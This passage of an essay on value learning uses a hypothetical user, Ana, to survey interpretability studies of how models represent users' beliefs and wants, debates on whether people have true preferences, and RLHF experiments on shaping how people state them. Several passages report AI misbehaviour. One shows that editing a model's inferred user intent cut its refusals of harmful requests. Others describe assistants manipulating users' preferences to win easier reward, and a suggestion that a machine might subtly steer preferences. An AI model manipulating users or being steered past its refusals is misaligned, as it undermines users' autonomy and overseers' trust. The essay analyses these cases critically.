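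*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines how larger models track beliefs. It tests three models, with 14 to 405 billion parameters, on stories in which two characters each fill a container with a different drink. According to the paper, the model tags each character, container and drink as first or second in the story. When asked a question, it uses the tags of the character and the container to find the tag of the right drink, then looks back to that place in the text to fetch the word.

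To test this, they copied activations from another story into the original. Suppose the answer to the original story is "coffee", the second drink mentioned, and the answer to the other story is "tea", the first drink mentioned. If the activations held the word, copying them would change the answer to "tea". If they held only the tag "first", the model would answer "beer", the first drink in the original story. Copying activations in the middle layers of Llama-3-70B changed the answer to "beer", and copying them in later layers changed it to "tea". Each experiment used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly.

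This is strong evidence that the models use information about who knows what. In this account, the model stores pointers and works out Noor's belief when someone asks, so nothing resembles a neuron for that belief. If models handle wants in the same way, an engineer might find a procedure instead of the variable that the retargeting strategy is designed for, and would have to work out how to connect a search to it.

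The best recent evidence about users comes from Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They asked three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions about the people in some 58,000 conversations. The questions covered 13 attributes, such as gender, income and whether the person meant harm. They then trained a small module to compress the model's internal state into 128 numbers and write them into a copy of the model that had not seen the conversation, so that the copy gave the same answers as the original. These numbers preserved nearly everything that probes could read from the full state.

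In Llama-3.1-8B, a targeted edit to the numbers flipped 78 per cent of answers about the chosen attribute, compared with 21 per cent for the same method on the raw activations and 13 per cent for a random edit. But the targeted edits also flipped an average of 37 per cent of answers about the other twelve attributes. The model's picture of the user affected its behaviour too. Shifting the inferred intent from hostile towards harmless cut refusals of the same harmful requests from 98 to 62 per cent.

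Holmov and colleagues also tested whether such findings hold in new situations. Earlier studies often trained probes on conversations that open with an explicit cue about the user. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar conversations but only about 0.4 on natural ones, where the model must infer who the user is. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on new ones. A probe that detects "I want to run" in Ana's messages might therefore fail on the evening when she only asks about the weather and the state of her shoes.

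The study has two limits as a guide to finding what a user wants. First, the answers it counts as correct are the model's own answers about the user, because Holmov and colleagues were studying the model's picture of people rather than the people themselves. Second, none of the 13 attributes is much like Ana's wish to run. The closest is whether the user means harm, and even that was hard to isolate. The directions for harmless intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a friendly style were nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical. An engineer who connected a search to "good intent" would therefore also connect it to trust in AI.

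Larger systems also adjust to the person they infer. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, report that when models such as Claude Sonnet 5 recognise the user as a particular AI researcher, they can express less confidence about their own behaviour and be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. In *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it*, probes for the user's age showed that a model updated its picture of the user within one or two turns of an unannounced change of user. This would help if Ana's partner picked up her phone. But another language model wrote the conversations, so the result may not carry over to real ones.

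*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the best models match people on many tests of theory of mind but do not always act in line with the mental states they predict in words. For example, an assistant might correctly answer that Ana wants to run and still plan her day around her snoozing.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) sets a higher standard of evidence. It describes a model with separate channels for an agent's beliefs and desires, and argues that accurate predictions alone do not show that the channels represent beliefs and desires. One test edits only the desires, leaving the agent's path and beliefs unchanged, and checks whether the predicted goal changes to match. For Ana, the edit would change "wants sleep" to "wants to run" and keep her belief that it is raining. The paper cautions that passing would not show that a real agent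 with those desires would behave as predicted, and it tests the model separately on agents the model has not seen. Because the designers built in a place for desires, the test can check how well the model uses it but not whether the model would have formed one unaided.

### Keeping the concept as the system learns

This design is more vulnerable to mechanistic re-description than an assistance game or Armstrong's synthesis, where designers write the agent-level description into the specification. An engineer who searches a world model can use only the concepts it contains at the time. If the system has come to predict Ana from her sleep cycles and the tone of the alarm, it may have no concept of her as an agent to find. If the engineer looks too early, the system may not have learned the concept yet, which one commenter on the retargeting proposal lists as an open problem. The engineer therefore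 has to act after the concept has formed and before something else replaces it.

*Agentic Large Language Models* reports evidence that, so far, representations of belief improve and become more reliable as models get larger and are trained to follow instructions. Tracking which things can act is also constantly useful for learning from text. Languages treat people, animals and objects differently in word order and case marking, according to research reviewed in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), and people more readily take living things for the agents of a sentence. None of this tests Steiner's worry about a learner with far more data and computing power, and systems that learn mostly from sensors would lack this help from text.

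A shared concept would be easier to preserve, but the evidence that models share one with people is mixed. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) found that people and language models diverged most in animacy, emotion and socialness. The proposed explanation is that these meanings depend on experience that text does not supply. If "person" were a natural abstraction as "tree" is, one would hope for better agreement in these areas. The finding is compatible with the weaker claim that models form a compact concept of a person that differs from ours in some of what it includes, but that difference could be what matters for value learning.

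Models agree somewhat better with one another. Holmov and colleagues aligned the user representations of two models with a single rotation and copied the first model's representation of a user into the second. Where the two had disagreed, the second then matched the first 53 or 54 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a random rotation. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) reports initial evidence that different models share a space of values. The study trained models to follow each of 66 values and predicted how the training would change their behaviour on the others. Predictions based on activations had a correlation of 0.45 with the real changes, compared with 0.05 for predictions based on written descriptions of the values. So the wording of a value is a poor guide to what a model has learned under that name. But these are values that the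 models themselves follow, and a model could follow honesty closely without representing what Ana wants.

Wentworth thought it would be useful to be able to translate an embedding of human values from one system into its successors. This transfer is a start, but it fails in nearly half of the contested cases, which makes it a poor basis for a goal. The three models were also similar in size and learned from similar text. A successor that modeled people as mechanisms rather than agents would be a much harder case, because it would have no matching concept for the rotation to align with.

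*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* suggests redirecting the search repeatedly during training, which looks more promising. If the concept changes gradually, engineers can follow it from one version of the system to the next. The system would also use the concept in its search as well as for prediction, which would give it a reason to keep something in that role. Further training could still change what the concept refers to, which is the problem concept extrapolation is meant to solve. Wentworth himself doubted that the strategy was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

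His other long-run suggestion is to let the first aligned system design its successors. He called this scary, because nobody could be sure that the first system was aligned. A more cautious designer could freeze the early model and make later systems consult it about what Ana wants. Re-description could not then remove the concept. But later systems would have to describe new situations in the frozen model's terms, and they would inherit all its mistakes about her. If it had labeled what Ana says she wants as "what Ana wants", later systems would keep using that label even as they learned more about her.

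## What could justify choosing one model of a person over another?

The designers of Ana's assistant need a normative assumption to choose between a model of her as a sleep-lover and a model of her as a weak-willed runner, but they might still have good reasons for their choice. What counts as a good reason depends partly on whether Ana has real preferences that a model can get right or wrong.

### Is there a right answer?

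In *Goodhart*, the last essay in a series on value learning, Steiner argues that even the exact state of a person's brain leaves room for different inferences about what that person wants. Anyone who looks for preferences in a collection of atoms has to decide which atoms belong to the person, how to infer wants from those atoms, and what to do when the person says different things at different times. Different decisions lead to different preferences, and Steiner thinks there are no "True Values" to check them against.

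The series is about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what people care about once they optimise for it. A school that teaches only the hundred questions on a test will raise its scores but educate its pupils worse. Steiner thinks one reasonable model of people's preferences can diverge only from another such model, whereas the usual fear is that a value learner will pursue an approximation of people's values into situations where it diverges from the values themselves.

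Steiner concludes that designers should model people as they want to be modelled. A machine would use what it learned about people's preferences to revise its choice of human model. It might also plan with its most accurate world model but decide what people want using a different model, closer to how they see themselves. He has not formalised this, because he thinks a formal version would for now contain parameters that hide the hard problems.

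Wentworth replied with the example of a robot that has a utility function written into it by an engineer. People who study the robot's circuits might ascribe different goals to it than people who study its code, but "the utility function the engineer wrote" still refers to one thing. So the fact that Ana fits several descriptions doesn't show that "what Ana wants" has no definite meaning. Another critic said Steiner had shown only that the right description is hard to find. Steiner answered that he was mostly arguing against the assumption that people have a utility function to compare a machine's results with.

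The realist view fits the way people talk about themselves. If Ana joined a running club and hated it, she might say she had been wrong about wanting to run. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* tries to preserve this way of talking without treating values as physical objects. People can learn about Harry Potter, though they only encounter him in books and films. According to the essay, people learn about their own values in a similar way, through the reward signals their brains receive.

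Wentworth's robot shows that Steiner's conclusion doesn't follow from the number of possible descriptions alone. But nobody wrote Ana's goals into her, so the example doesn't show a designer where to find them. Armstrong makes a similar complaint about theories on which a person already has a true utility function, since none of them includes an effective method for discovering it.

### Does a person have a utility function?

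*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that utility functions describe people badly. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. People sometimes face choices where neither is true. The paper's example is someone who must either stay in a democracy, where they are at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country where they would have material security but no political freedom.

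Such a gap in someone's preferences is different from a tie. Suppose a run and a lie-in are each worth exactly 5 to Ana. If a softer pillow adds 0.1 to the lie-in, she should then prefer the lie-in. If she still can't say which she prefers, no pair of numbers describes her preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that preferences leave out the reasons behind them. For instance, a machine can't infer from Ana's preference for running over sleeping whether a treadmill would do. They propose a three-stage model of human decisions, in which a person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other as far as possible in that context, and then decides. The model leaves a gap where the person can't weigh the values.

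The paper suggests explaining mistakes as the result of a sensible use of limited time and attention. Habits, for instance, save people the effort of planning. The researchers think this might avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because it restricts which planners a machine considers. The approach would also give more weight to decisions people make after longer thought, which favours what Ana says in the evening. That is a normative assumption, though a more principled one than a list of known biases.

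Utility functions also serve as a standard of rationality, usually defended on the grounds that anyone who falls short of it can lose out in a series of trades. Suppose Ana can't compare a gym membership with a new mattress, or the mattress with a slightly worse gym membership. She might swap the good membership for the mattress, then the mattress for the worse membership. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, drawing on recent work in decision theory, answer that she can avoid the loss by refusing any option worse than one she has already given up. This rule makes gaps in her preferences less of a liability, but it does not make sense of circular preferences, such as those in Armstrong's dessert example. The standard of rationality also doesn't help to decide which preferences are acceptable, because someone can pursue a cruel goal with perfect consistency.

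The paper proposes aligning a machine with norms for its social role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on, rather than with anyone's preferences. A good assistant would not assume it knows what its user wants. When the user faces options they can't compare, it would help them understand the choice without favoring an answer. It would let their values develop without manipulating them, and might refuse to harm other people. The paper still accepts a single reward function for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost.

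It may be easier to agree on an assistant's role than on what Ana wants. People who disagree about her wishes might all accept that a phone assistant may wake her only if she asked it to the evening before and hasn't cancelled. But the assistant would need a human model to decide whether a mumbled "go away" at six counts as cancelling. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want the assistant to have a detailed model of how people decide, and they treat learning a user's preferences as a separate task from learning how to help. Agreed norms would reduce the damage a wrong human model can do, but they wouldn't remove the need for a human model.

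### Values without a common scale

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) extends the point about incomparable options, starting from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's claim that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin is right, there are no correct weights for these values. Spizzirri objects that a machine in an assistance game can be uncertain about which utility function a person has, but must assume that the person has one.

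Instead of using a single score, a designer could score each option separately on each value and discard an option only if another is better on one value and no worse on the rest. Spizzirri argues that this postpones the problem, because when the machine acts it still has to apply some weights, choose arbitrarily among the remaining options or ask a person. He thinks asking about every decision is impractical. He also rejects settling conflicts by people's preferences about how to settle them, since those preferences can conflict too.

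The argument is stronger against some of the three designs than others. It applies directly to a standard assistance game, which assumes a single shared reward. Armstrong's synthesis also produces one utility function, and its normalisation step puts values on a common scale. But Armstrong says he is constructing that function, and claims only that the result would be acceptable. To refute him, Spizzirri would need to show that weights can't be good enough unless they are correct. The search for a concept inside a world model doesn't assume a utility function, because Wentworth leaves open what form people's values take. But a machine that searches for plans scoring well on that concept still needs some way to rank them.

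All three designs therefore face the problem when they act, but so does Ana. Every morning she either gets up or stays in bed, whether or not rest and fitness have a common scale. She doesn't need correct weights to make that choice, and she is entitled to make it because it is her morning. Asking her takes little effort. Spizzirri's objection matters more for a machine that makes thousands of decisions an hour, or one whose decisions affect people with conflicting values.

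He worries more broadly about *closure*, his term for fixing a machine's objective and the concepts it uses to interpret that objective. Any of the designs could have this problem, including a frozen early model that later systems consult about Ana. He would prefer systems that revise their concepts through continuing contact with people, but he admits that the systems' values might drift from human ones in ways that are hard to detect.

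### Testing a human model

If designers can't check a model of a person against what that person wants, they can still test how well it predicts what the person does. A model that predicts Ana will never set her alarm is wrong if she sets it. But predictive accuracy can't justify choosing between models that predict equally well, and the most accurate model may not include wants at all. Steiner warns that always preferring the most detailed model leads to conclusions such as "the human wants to follow the laws of physics".

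The designers could also ask Ana which model she endorses. To use her answer, though, the assistant must interpret it with a human model.

| Starting model | "I want to run", at ten in the evening | "Leave me alone", at six in the morning | Model she seems to endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-willed runner | Her considered view | Temptation | Weak-willed runner |
| Sleep-lover | Something people like to hear | Her real preference | Sleep-lover |
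| Habit mechanism | A response to a question | A response to a noise | None |

Steiner concedes that his proposal is self-referential and considers this acceptable. He thinks people may want a machine to reason about them in a particular way without having any deep justification. He also accepts that where a value learner ends up depends on where it starts. In Ana's case, the endorsement test eliminates the habit mechanism. But the other two models each pass by their own standards, so the test gives no basis for choosing between them.

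The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes an argument that gives another reason for caution about endorsement. He argues that people say "I'm going to quit smoking" mainly because of how it feels to say it and how they expect listeners to react. What quitting would be like has less influence, even if the speaker is sincere. Ana might say "I want to run" for similar reasons.

Other people could help break the tie. Ana's friends may remember how she talked about running before she bought the phone. But their approval of exercise may be the only reason they agree that she wants to run. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn against just counting votes. If most of the people labeling training data don't notice a form of discrimination, a system trained on their labels will cause harm. They suggest giving more weight to the people a decision affects most. On most mornings that is Ana, so the designers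 are back to asking her, although her partner should have a say about the doorbell.

Designers could also leave the choice of model open and look for an action that works reasonably well under every plausible model. Suppose the assistant can suggest leaving the phone across the room, have the friend ring the doorbell, or do nothing. The numbers below are invented and show how much better or worse off Ana is than if the assistant does nothing.

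| If Ana is really | Do nothing | Phone across the room | Doorbell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sleep-lover | 0 | −1 | −6 |
| A weak-willed runner | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Snoozing from habit, and would love to run | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Average | 0 | 1.3 | **1.7** |
| Worst result | **0** | −1 | −6 |
| Largest regret | 6 | **4** | 6 |

The doorbell has the best average, doing nothing has the best worst case, and moving the phone has the smallest possible regret. So designers who look for a robust action still have to decide what robustness means. They also have to decide which models to include, since a model on which Ana wants the opposite of everything would make any helpful action look harmful. And they have to assume that a 6 under one model means as much as a 6 under another. Steiner lists comparing preferences across models as an open problem.

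Steiner gives a good reason not to rely on averages. Imagine ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate a strange new meal 2 out of 10, and one rates it 1,000 out of 10. The new meal averages 101.8, far more than a meal that all ten rate 8. If one model were true and nobody knew which, averaging would be the standard approach. Steiner thinks no model is the true one, so he would give more weight to the pessimistic ratings and avoid situations where reasonable models disagree wildly. A realist could reach a similar result by doubting the model that produced the 1,000. One commenter pointed out that the future will often be unlike the past, especially if people want AI to invent new technology, so a machine can't always stay where the models agree.

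For Ana, prediction favours the habit mechanism, while endorsement favours running if she is asked in the evening and sleep if she is asked in the morning. Her friends would probably say she wants to run. None of these tests is neutral enough to overrule the others. But the designers can use prediction to discard bad models, and robustness to limit what the assistant does while the choice among the remaining models is unsettled. Moving the phone leaves Ana free to go back to bed, so a mistake would do her little harm.

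### Fitting people to the model

Designers can also reduce the mismatch between a person and a human model by changing how the person behaves. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a system infers a reward function from people's choices between pairs of examples.

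In the main experiments, people compared short paths of a delivery vehicle on a grid. Each move subtracted 1 point, a coin added 1 and reaching the destination added 50. Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from the destination and makes three moves. On one path it picks up a coin but ends up eleven moves away, while on the other it heads straight for the destination and ends up seven away.

| | Coin path | Straight path |
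|---|---|---|
| Points so far | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Final total with the best moves from there | −2 − 11 + 50 = 37 | −3 − 7 + 50 = 40 |
| Regret | 3 | 0 |

A person who judges by the points so far prefers the coin path, while one who judges by regret (how far the moves fall short of the best ones) prefers the straight path. If the system assumes that people judge by points so far, it will take a choice of the straight path as evidence that coins are worth little.

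Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to judge paths either by points or by regret. They showed some participants the points or the regret for each path and trained others to calculate one or the other. For the rest, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| Method | Target | People (with method / control) | Significant shift towards target? | Better reward function learned? |
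|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figures | Points | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the figures | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Points | 10 / 10 | Yes | No |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Points | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Changing the question | Points | 9 / 9 | Yes, but small | Yes |
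| Changing the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | No | Yes |

The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out. Showing people the figures would be impractical because it requires already knowing the reward function. In another experiment, the grid had tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places. One question was meant to make people consider where the vehicle ended up, even by luck, but it significantly shifted their answers towards regret. The groups were small, except for those shown the figures, but the results show that how researchers ask for a preference can change both the answer and what a system learns from it.

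Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. That distinction was easy to keep in their experiment because they had taught participants what coins and destinations were worth, but nobody has taught Ana what a run is worth. She may choose the run if the assistant asks which morning reflects better decision-making, and the lie-in if it asks which has better immediate outcomes. A realist can say that one question reveals her preference better than the other. If Steiner is right, the designers may have partly created her preference by choosing the question.

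Some influence of this kind is harmless. If the assistant tells Ana that it will treat a snooze as "let me sleep today", she can use the button deliberately, which makes the assistant's model of her more accurate. The influence becomes manipulation if it works only because she doesn't notice it, or if its purpose is to make her easier to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe how a machine could acquire that purpose. If it adds up reward across different situations, it gains by persuading its user to give it easier instructions, for example by persuading Ana to stop wanting to run.

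Armstrong expects people to answer "no!" when a machine tells them what they really prefer, even if its synthesis of their preferences is good. He suggests involving them in constructing the synthesis. He also suggests that designers who were confident the result was safe might want the machine to subtly manipulate people's preferences towards it. A commenter objected that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the machine less and rebel more.

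Manipulation would also make endorsement useless as a test, because an assistant could pass by changing Ana until she agreed with its model of her. Her agreement is better evidence if she gives it before the assistant starts to influence her and knows what that influence will be. Even this would not settle every case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people adapt their preferences to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and that nobody has a clear general rule for telling legitimate changes in preference from illegitimate ones.
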